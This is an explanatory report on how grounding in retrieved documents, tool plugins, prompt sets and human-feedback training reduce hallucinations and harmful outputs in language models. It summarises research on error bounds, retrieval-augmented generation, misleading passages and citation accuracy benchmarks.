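# Grounding, plugins and human feedback as ways to reduce hallucinations and harmful outputs in language models

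## What are these methods, and which errors are they meant to correct?

Grounding, plugins, application-specific prompt sets and training on human feedback are four ways of correcting a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. After its first training, a model writes fluently but is often wrong. It will state an invented date of birth as confidently as the boiling point of water, and it will produce abuse or dangerous instructions if the request invites them. Before releasing such a model to the public, developers therefore give it documents to answer from, a search engine or calculator it can call, instructions and examples written for one application, and further training on people's judgements of its answers.

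### How a base model produces text

The first training stage is pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, until it assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model. Most of the training text comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, reports that Dolma, an openly published collection, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages.

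To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The most likely token after "The capital of France is" is "Paris" because the sentence nearly always continues that way in the training text. The model will also complete "She was born on" with a date, because a date is the most likely continuation, whether or not the training text included her date of birth.

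A base model has other faults. It continues a text when the user wants an answer, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. Whatever is common in the training text is common in the output, as Barolo points out, and web text contains misconceptions and abuse. The training text also ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so at release its weights held nothing about the previous ten months.

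### What each addition changes

A developer who wants better answers can change the weights, the text the model reads before it answers, or the services it can call.

In grounding, a developer places outside material in the model's input and has the model base its answer on that material. In the most common form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for each question and adds what it finds to the input. This does not change the model's weights, but a developer can also change them by training the model on documents paired with answers that the documents support.

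A plugin, which most developers now call a tool, is an outside service. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a sum. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. Plugins and grounding overlap when the plugin is a search engine, but a plugin can also calculate or send an email, and the model's own output triggers it.

"Application-specific prompt set" covers two practices. A developer can put standing instructions (a system prompt) and a few worked examples in front of every user's message, which changes only the model's input. Or the developer can train the model on the examples, which changes its weights. This is called supervised fine-tuning, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as training on prompts paired with high-quality responses.

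Training on human feedback also changes a language model's weights. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to favour answers that the second model scores highly.

| Addition | Changes the weights? | Changes the text read? | Adds services? |
|---|---|---|---|
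| Grounding | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Plugins | Often | Yes, through their results | Yes |
| Prompt set placed in the input | No | Yes | No |
| Prompt set used for training | Yes | No | No |
| Human feedback | Yes | No | No |

The "often" in the row for plugins reflects early practice. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques of this sort and estimated how much computing each used. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools took about 0.1% of the computing spent on pretraining, and teaching one to browse the web took about 0.01%. Training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on human feedback took about 0.31%. Putting solved examples in the input needed no training, only more computing each time the model ran. These figures are for models of that period. According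 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability were coming increasingly from what developers do after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use.

The term "post-training" has two senses in the literature. The narrow sense covers only changes to the model's weights. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses it for supervised fine-tuning followed by training on preferences, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, uses it for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise puts additions such as web access and content filters in a separate stage, "system integration". Davidson and colleagues use the broad sense, in which "post-training enhancements" cover everything after the initial training, including prompts and tools. This report uses the broad sense from here on, because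 the narrow one would exclude half of the methods.

### Factual errors, unsupported claims and harmful outputs

"Hallucination" usually means a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. These are different faults, since an unsupported statement may still be true.

A factual error is a claim that is false about the world. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Six months later, the same researchers asked three chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers.

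An unsupported claim lacks backing in the source the model was supposed to use. For example, a model summarising a clinical trial might write that doctors followed the patients for twelve months when the trial report gives no period. Even if the figure is right, the summary is at fault because it implies that the figure is in the report. Researchers who test models on supplied documents often count such claims as errors. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* defines a hallucination as an output that a checker cannot verify in the manuscripts and other materials provided.

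Harmful output, a separate problem from hallucination, is text or action that helps someone do harm or is itself abusive or dangerous. For example, a procedure for making a nerve agent is harmful because it is correct and usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies fabricated information under malfunctions and help with weapons under malicious use.

Because these errors differ, a method that corrects one can leave another in place. If a firm grounds its assistant in a two-year-old staff handbook and the method works perfectly, every answer will match the handbook, but some will be false because the rules have changed since. A search plugin may correct a wrong birthday and also retrieve the procedure for making a nerve agent. Training the model to refuse requests for that procedure does not make it more accurate about birthdays. The aims can also conflict, since correcting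 the factual errors in an invented weapon recipe could make the answer more dangerous.

Different factual errors also need different fixes. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it is poorly suited to counting letters. Giving it another document would not fix this, but a few lines of code that count the letters would.

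Early figures for human feedback hint at the same unevenness. Davidson and colleagues expressed each gain as the increase in pretraining compute needed to produce the same improvement. InstructGPT's gain in following instructions was equivalent to a more than 3,900-fold increase, but it showed no gain on many other language benchmarks. This was only one model, now several generations old, and the benchmarks did not test for hallucination. Still, the results suggest that human feedback improved how the model responded to requests more than what it could get right.

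### Why error-free training text still produces errors

Some of a language model's false statements come from false statements in its training text, but cleaning that text would not eliminate errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a base model will produce errors even if every sentence it learns from is true.

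Their argument compares two tasks. One is to generate valid text. The other is to look at a text and judge whether it is valid, a yes-or-no problem that they call "Is-It-Valid". They show that generating is at least as hard as judging, in this sense:

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny when false texts far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are false texts picked uniformly at random.

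The factor of two comes from using a language model as a judge, which any model can do by labeling a text "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and "invalid" otherwise. One of the two mistakes this judge can make is to label a false text valid. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the judge labeled it valid, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error as to the judge's.

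The judge may instead reject valid texts because the model has given them low probabilities. Suppose such texts make up 30% of real writing, and hence 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its own output below the judge's threshold. Few valid texts fall there, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for almost none of the output. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be false texts, which is again twice 15%.

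Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This proof requires only that the model place about as much probability above that single line as real text does, and δ is the gap between the two. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because if one existed, scaling the probabilities above the line up or down would improve the model's predictions.

Errors are therefore more likely where correct text is hard to tell from incorrect text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, no method can use that text to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

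A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the number of such cases from the training text. For example, if the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further mentions from the same sources should concern people not yet seen. If a calibrated base model is asked for birthdays in those same proportions, about one question in five will concern an unseen person, and the date it gives for such a person will be wrong in 364 cases out of 365. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model can be expected to err on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors need not fall on the people mentioned once, because they are used only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model may well have memorised their dates.

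"At least 20%" simplifies the bound by leaving out corrections that lower it. For birthdays, one correction subtracts about half a percentage point. Another shrinks as the training set grows. By the paper's formula, it is about 1.5 points with a hundred million training examples but nearly 12 with one million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get down to roughly the same figure, so for facts of this kind the bound is close to the best a model can do without giving up calibration.

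Models seldom get country capitals wrong, by contrast, because the training text repeats them often and almost none appear only once. But models have long invented book and article references, even though these also tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because neural networks store lists of titles poorly, which is a reason to read the bound as a minimum rather than a forecast.

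Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose from about 0 to about 50% of the models' output. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate could stay below the share of one-off facts without breaking the bound. They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In one of these, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so calibration worsened while errors fell, as the theory allows. The evidence is limited because the language models were versions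 of T5 and GPT-2, which are tiny by present standards, and the size of the effect varied between them. Two of the theory's authors also reviewed the paper for the journal.

The bound applies to calibrated base models, so it does not set a minimum error rate for every model that developers later build from one. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is so badly calibrated that δ becomes too large for the inequality to restrict the error rate. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-corrected model to be poorly calibrated in their sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post on the research, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Scoring that rewards guessing is a large part of why models so often answer anyway.

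### Counting errors

When a model can decline to answer, a single number can't fully describe its performance. On questions with a single right answer, accuracy is the share the model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share for which it gives no specific answer. The three add up to 100%.

OpenAI reports these rates for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table below scales them to counts per 100 questions, and the last two columns are calculated by division.

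| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers attempted | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54% | 33% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but its error rate is almost three times as high. GPT-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate can correctly be given as 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on whether one divides its errors by the questions asked, the answers attempted or the questions it failed to get right. When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, o4-mini erred on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, so the figures also vary somewhat between runs.

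Published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. Miao and Kearns divide by the number of statements a model generates. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports a rate of 74.4%, or 1,875 of 2,520 assessments of medical images. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* counts whole responses that contain any hallucination, 685 of 1,876, or about 37%. That method counts a long answer with one invented detail the same as an entirely invented answer, and it gives models that write longer answers more chances to fail. The gap between 74% and 37% is not evidence that models are twice as bad at reading images as at diagnosing. Both medical studies also tested models that newer ones have since replaced, such as Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

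## How does grounding in external documents change an answer?

When grounding adds the sentence "Staff may carry five days of leave into the next year" to a model's input, the most likely answer to a question about leave contains "five", for the same reason that "Paris" is the most likely word after "The capital of France is". The answer then depends on which text the software adds and whether the model uses it.

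### From a document to a cited answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" and described a system that answered questions using Wikipedia. Current systems still follow most of its steps.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages, because a whole handbook is too long and too varied to match against one question. Lewis and colleagues split the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. The position of the cuts matters because if one passage ends with "Staff may carry over five days" and the next begins with "except during probation", a search may return the rule without the exception.

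A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector. Both encoders are trained to give a question and a passage that answers it vectors with a large inner product, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The two texts don't need to share any words, so a question about "holiday" can match a passage about "annual leave".

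The search looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest inner products with the question's vector. Lewis and colleagues used an index that finds the best matches approximately, without comparing the question with all 21 million passages, and trained their system with the top five or ten passages for each question. They also tried an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the question. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the system gave the expected answer to 31.8% of questions with word matching and 44.0% with vectors. When the task was to check claims against Wikipedia, word matching did slightly better, perhaps because such claims contain many names.

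The software then adds the passages and the question to the model's input, and the model writes its answer token by token. Lewis and colleagues paired the question with one passage at a time and combined the results. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a successor, Fusion-in-Decoder, that joined the passages so the model could draw on several at once. Assistants today generally receive all the passages in one long input.

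Many systems attach citations to their answers. A developer can instruct or train the model to cite passages as it writes. Alternatively, the model can answer from memory, and other software then looks for supporting passages. This tends to produce poor citations, because the model wrote its answer without seeing any passages and there may be none that support it.

### The probability of an answer

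Lewis and colleagues express the probability of an answer as a sum over the passages that the search returned:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ pη(z | x) × ∏ pθ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and z is a passage. The sum Σ runs over the k passages that the search ranked highest, and the product ∏ runs over the tokens of the answer.

- pη(z | x) is the weight that the retriever, the part that searches, gives to passage z for this question. The letter η stands for the retriever's adjustable numbers.
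- pθ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the language model, with weights θ, gives to the next token of the answer after reading the question, passage z and the answer so far.

The product is the ordinary formula for the probability of a text, with a question and a passage added to the model's input. The formula uses "≈" because the sum includes only the top k passages and leaves out the millions ranked below them.

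For a question x, the retriever gives each passage z a weight pη(z | x) proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) is the passage's vector and q(x) is the question's. A passage whose inner product is larger by 1 than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight.

Suppose a search for how many days of leave employees can carry over returns this year's handbook page with weight 0.7 and an old one with weight 0.3. The model answers "five days" with probability 0.9 given the current page and 0.2 given the old page. The overall probability of "five days" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the retriever had swapped the weights, it would have been 0.41, with the same language model and pages.

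Training adjusted the retriever and the language model together to raise the probability of the correct answers to a set of questions. Nobody had to mark the right passage for each question. When a passage made the correct answer more likely than other passages did, training gave that passage more weight. Lewis and colleagues kept the document encoder fixed because changing it would have required periodically recomputing the 21 million vectors.

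This version of the formula, RAG-Sequence, bases each complete answer on one passage at a time. Another version, RAG-Token, takes the sum separately for every token, so different parts of an answer can come from different passages. For example, an answer might consist of two book titles, each treated as one token, and draw on two equally weighted passages. One passage makes the first title 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and the other passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the full answer a probability of 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

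Lewis and colleagues examined a text their model generated about Hemingway, which named two of his novels. When the model began each title, it gave a high weight to the retrieved passage that mentioned that novel, but the weights evened out after the first token. The model without retrieval could also complete "The Sun" as "The Sun Also Rises". The passage had prompted the model to start the title, and the model completed it from memory.

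A system that puts all its passages into one input does not compute this sum. The retriever's scores determine which passages the model reads, and the model weighs them internally. The formula still separates two sources of error. The retriever may favour a bad passage, or the model may give the right answer a low probability even when it has a good passage.

Lewis and colleagues' RAG-Sequence, which combines retrieval with a language model of 400 million weights, gave the expected answer to 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions. T5, which has 11 billion weights and no retrieval, did so for 34.5%. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue written using retrieval and one written by the same kind of model without it. They found the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%. All these models are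 much smaller than current ones and store far less knowledge, so the size of the gain does not carry over.

### Three things called a grounding dataset

"Grounding dataset" can mean the documents a system consults when it answers, a training set that pairs documents with answers they support, or a test set of questions and documents. Changing a consulted document can change the next answer, whereas changing the test set affects only the score. A change to the training set has no effect until someone retrains the model, and even then the main purpose is to teach the model how to use sources, not to store their contents.

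Developers may train a system on some questions from a public collection such as Natural Questions, test it on others, and have it consult Wikipedia in both cases. The training and test questions may also differ in ways that matter. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined HotPotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from two articles, and found that the retrieved passages were enough to answer over 88% of the training questions but only 44% of those used for testing. In training, a model would seldom see a question that its passages could not answer.

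### Training a model to use its sources

Telling a model to cite sources does not guarantee that the sources support its answer. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes AGREE, a method that trains models to give answers that their cited sources support. The training needs questions but no reference answers.

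For each question, software retrieves five passages and the model writes several answers from them. A separate model then estimates whether each passage supports each sentence. If the best match scores above a threshold, the sentence gets a citation to that passage. Otherwise it counts as unsupported. An answer's grounding score is the average support for its sentences. Only the answer with the highest score goes into the training set, with its citations and a list of its unsupported sentences. Supervised fine-tuning on about 4,500 questions then teaches the model to produce the answer, the citations and the list.

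After training, when the model marks a sentence in its answer as unsupported, the software searches again with that sentence as the query, and the model writes a new answer. For example, the model answered that the world's largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska, but the passage it cited did not establish the record. Another search found a passage stating that the wave there was the highest ever recorded.

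The table gives results for text-bison, a Google model of the time. Citation recall measures how fully the cited passages support the sentences in an answer. The prompted version received a few worked examples but no training. The measure of correctness differs between the test sets, and the last set, which contains customer-service questions, had no reference answers.

| Test set | Citation recall, prompted | Trained | Trained, with further searches | Correct answers, prompted | Trained | Trained, with further searches |
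|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 53.1 |
| StrategyQA | 13.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| ASQA | 47.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| QAMPARI | 22.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| Customer service | 30.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 | – | – | – |

Training made the answers much better supported, including on the last three sets, which supplied no training questions. It hardly made them more correct. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the passages, which limited both the prompted and trained models because they read the same ones. Further searches brought in new passages and raised correctness by a few points at most, but took about four times as much computation.

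The gain in citation recall may be somewhat overstated, because the same kind of automatic judge that chose the training answers also graded the results. If it wrongly accepts some citations, the model will learn to write similar ones, and the test will count them as correct. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on this judge, which is poor at recognising partial support. They also warn that a plausible but wrong citation can make an unsupported statement more convincing. Both models they trained are long obsolete, and newer ones may cite better with prompting alone.

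### Missing, outdated and false passages

Grounding can fail before the model writes anything, because the needed document may not be in the collection or may take more than one search to find. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the specifications of the server used in "Project X". A search finds the project's documents, but they contain only the server's ID number. The specifications have to be looked up by that number in another database, so a system that searches only once does not find them.

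"Agentic" systems let the model plan further searches until it has enough material. This can solve the server problem, but it adds a risk. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a model may invent something at an early step and then use it in the next search. If it misreads the server's ID, every later search may concern the wrong machine.

Lewis and colleagues measured the effect of outdated documents. They asked their system who held each of 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named about 70% of the office-holders correctly when using Wikipedia from the matching year, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders when using the 2016 version. The system could therefore reflect a change of government without retraining, but only if someone updated the documents.

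Passages can also be current and still misleading. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions, each about a particular time, place or entity. One type asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date. Each question has a correct passage and two misleading ones. One misleading passage truthfully gives the figure for another year or state, and the other falsely gives that same figure for the year and state in the question. Every question includes an option for insufficient information.

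The experiment covered six open-weight models and included only questions that a model answered correctly with no passage. A true but inapplicable passage led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and a false one did so in 75.4%. When the correct passage was also present, the rates fell to 0.9% for the inapplicable passage and 21.0% for the false one. With the false and correct passages together, 38.1% of answers were wrong when the false passage came first, and 3.9% were wrong when the correct passage came first.

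When asked separately whether the inapplicable passages applied to the question, the models recognised only 62.4% as inapplicable. Even when a model got this right, it chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, but mainly because they abstained more. It also lowered accuracy, even when the correct passage was there. The six models were small, with 8 to 32 billion weights, and had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first. Large models that reason before answering may be better at noticing a wrong year, but this experiment did not include any.

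### When the source contradicts the model's memory

A document in a model's input may give a different answer from the one the model learned in pretraining. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that studies indicate models often ignore such conflicting text. If they usually did, grounding could not correct outdated knowledge. Other experiments suggest the opposite, and much of the difference is due to how the tests were designed.

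*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two studies in which models read passages that contradicted what they had learned. Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in real passages with a wrong one, and models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, so a text might call Lyon the capital of France and then describe the Eiffel Tower. Jeripity Venkata argues that such inconsistencies account for the gap between the two results.

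His own experiment used 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects, and put one sentence with a wrong answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's earlier answer, and the user presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed with it. The rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Models were more likely to keep their answers on well-known subjects.

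These results don't show that the models believed the sentence. A person who reads "The director of this film is David Nutter. Who directed it?" may reasonably take the first sentence as given. Instructions also had a strong effect. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed the document when told to rely only on it, but followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who cautions that the plausibility of the wrong answers affected results.

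Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found similar instability in 31 open models. They gave each model a false statement, such as "London is the capital of Poland", followed by a question about the same fact. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often. Adding a fluent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to answer in line with that statement. Changing only the wording of the question could shift the share of answers from memory by 80 percentage points or more. Post-training had no consistent effect. Compared with the base models, the share of answers from memory fell by about 13 points in the Qwen3 family and rose by about 21 points in one version of Ministral.

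A model can err by ignoring a correct source or by following a false one. *ClashEval* (2024) measured both errors in models of that year. GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer in 4.1% of cases where only the source was right, but followed the wrong source in 60.8% of cases where only its own answer was right. Claude Opus followed the wrong source in 31.3% of such cases. Together with Jeripity Venkata's results for newer models, this suggests that a clear statement in the input usually outweighs memory, so whether grounding helps or harms an answer depends on whether the documents are more accurate than the model's memory.

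### When the passages do not contain the answer

A passage can be true, current and on the right subject without answering the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" web page error its name. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is enough to answer this, but one that only explains that the error means the server can't find the page is not.

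Joren and colleagues call the context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so that software can check for sufficiency without access to the right answer. If a question is about a particular year, the check should therefore reject a passage about a different year, but it would accept a false passage about the right one.

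To apply the definition on a large scale, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro read each question with its passages and label them sufficient or insufficient. Its labels agreed with those of human experts in 93% of 115 test cases. When they used it on three public question sets, the passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, whose creators had chosen the web pages by hand, but for fewer than half of those in HotPotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

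Joren and colleagues also sorted models' responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows the percentage of each for the 115 cases with human labels.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Wrong | No answer | Insufficient: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
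| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

Even with sufficient passages, the models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 25% of the questions. Better retrieval would not have prevented these errors. Joren and colleagues traced some of them, in the larger question sets, to models failing to combine the facts in the passages or do the arithmetic. In other cases, the source contradicted the reference answer, so a model could repeat its source and still be marked wrong. *SoK* adds that models may overlook material in the middle of a long input.

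When the passages were insufficient, most models abstained about half the time, and three of the four answered more than a third of the questions wrongly. The samples are small, with 63 questions that had sufficient passages and 52 that did not, so Claude's 3.2% represents two answers.

Models also abstained less often when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the additional answers were correct, but others were errors that the models would not otherwise have made. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may well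 be harder.

All these models date from 2024. Newer open models can still invent answers when the documents contain nothing on the subject. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes questions about things that do not exist in the supplied documents. GLM-4.6 made up an answer to 10.2% of these with shorter documents and 78.6% with longer ones. Most models made up answers more often as the text grew, but Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000.

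Having the system decline whenever its passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers. On the three public question sets, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess would often succeed. In other cases, the model could supply the answer, or the one fact missing from the passages, from its training.

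Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model uses both to predict the risk of error, and the system abstains when that risk is above a threshold the developer sets. Among the questions answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10% for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Compared with using confidence alone, Gemma gained more than 10% at the strictest settings on HotPotQA but nothing on MuSiQue, where it got most questions wrong. Training a small model to say "I don't know" did not make it abstain more than ordinary retrieval did.

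### Retrieval and abstention in 1,000 questions

A hypothetical example shows how these failures add up. A system receives 1,000 questions and finds an adequate passage for 800 of them. It answers all 800 and gets 5% wrong, which makes 40 errors. It also answers 120 of the other 200 and gets 80% of those wrong, which makes 96 more. About 70% of the 136 errors therefore come from the fifth of the questions for which retrieval failed.

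If the system instead answers only 10% of those 200 questions, with the same 80% error rate, it makes 16 errors on them instead of 96, and 56 in total, even though retrieval and reading are no better. It also loses 20 correct answers that it would have given by luck or from memory. A real system might lose fewer if it answered the questions on which it was most confident.

The developer could improve retrieval instead, so that the system finds adequate passages for 900 questions. The table compares the options.

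| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 800 passages, answers 60% of the rest | 784 | 136 | 80 |
| Finds 800 passages, answers 10% of the rest | 764 | 56 | 180 |
| Finds 900 passages, answers 60% of the rest | 867 | 93 | 40 |
| Finds 900 passages, answers 10% of the rest | 857 | 53 | 90 |

How much grounding reduces errors thus depends on how often retrieval succeeds and what the model does when retrieval fails. With these figures, abstention removes more errors than better retrieval does, while better retrieval adds correct answers. If a system already abstains on most questions without an adequate passage, finding 100 more passages removes only three errors but adds 93 correct answers.

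## How far does grounding reduce hallucinations in practice?

Web search can halve a leading model's error rate on difficult questions, but many errors remain, and they are harder to spot. In a test published in February 2026, search cut the error rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, from 54% to 38%. In a separate test, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, answered about 9% of questions incorrectly, but more than half of the correct overviews contained information that the linked sources did not support. The tests used different questions and measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

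### Checking citations in law, research, medicine and programming

The figures for Claude and GPT-5.2 come from *HalluHard* (2026), a set of 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers, another language model reads the exchange and writes a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so every conversation has three answers. The tested model is told to cite its sources in the text and, in the legal version, to end every sentence that relies on a source with a citation.

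To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming. In the first three fields, software extracts up to five cited claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, then searches the web for the cited source, opens it and checks whether it matches the citation and whether it supports the claim.

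Suppose an answer cites *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), the US Supreme Court ruling against racially segregated public schools. Giving the year as 1964 would be a reference error, because the citation would match no real record. If the answer cites the case correctly but says the ruling set a deadline for integrating schools, it makes a content error, because the 1954 ruling set no deadline.

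Under these strict rules, a single wrong page number fails a citation, and a claim that the source supports only in part counts as unsupported. A lawyer might forgive some of these faults. However, the judge receives only claims with a citation, so a false statement without one does not count. If a model says it would need to check a source, the judge records an abstention rather than an error.

Programming answers need a different check, because a function that the judge can't find online may be defined earlier in the answer. The judge therefore reads the whole answer and looks for faults in the installation steps, imports (lines that load outside code) and function calls. If it finds any fault, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination.

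### Where web search helped

The table shows the percentage of claims that failed in each field. For programming, it shows the percentage of answers.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
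| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

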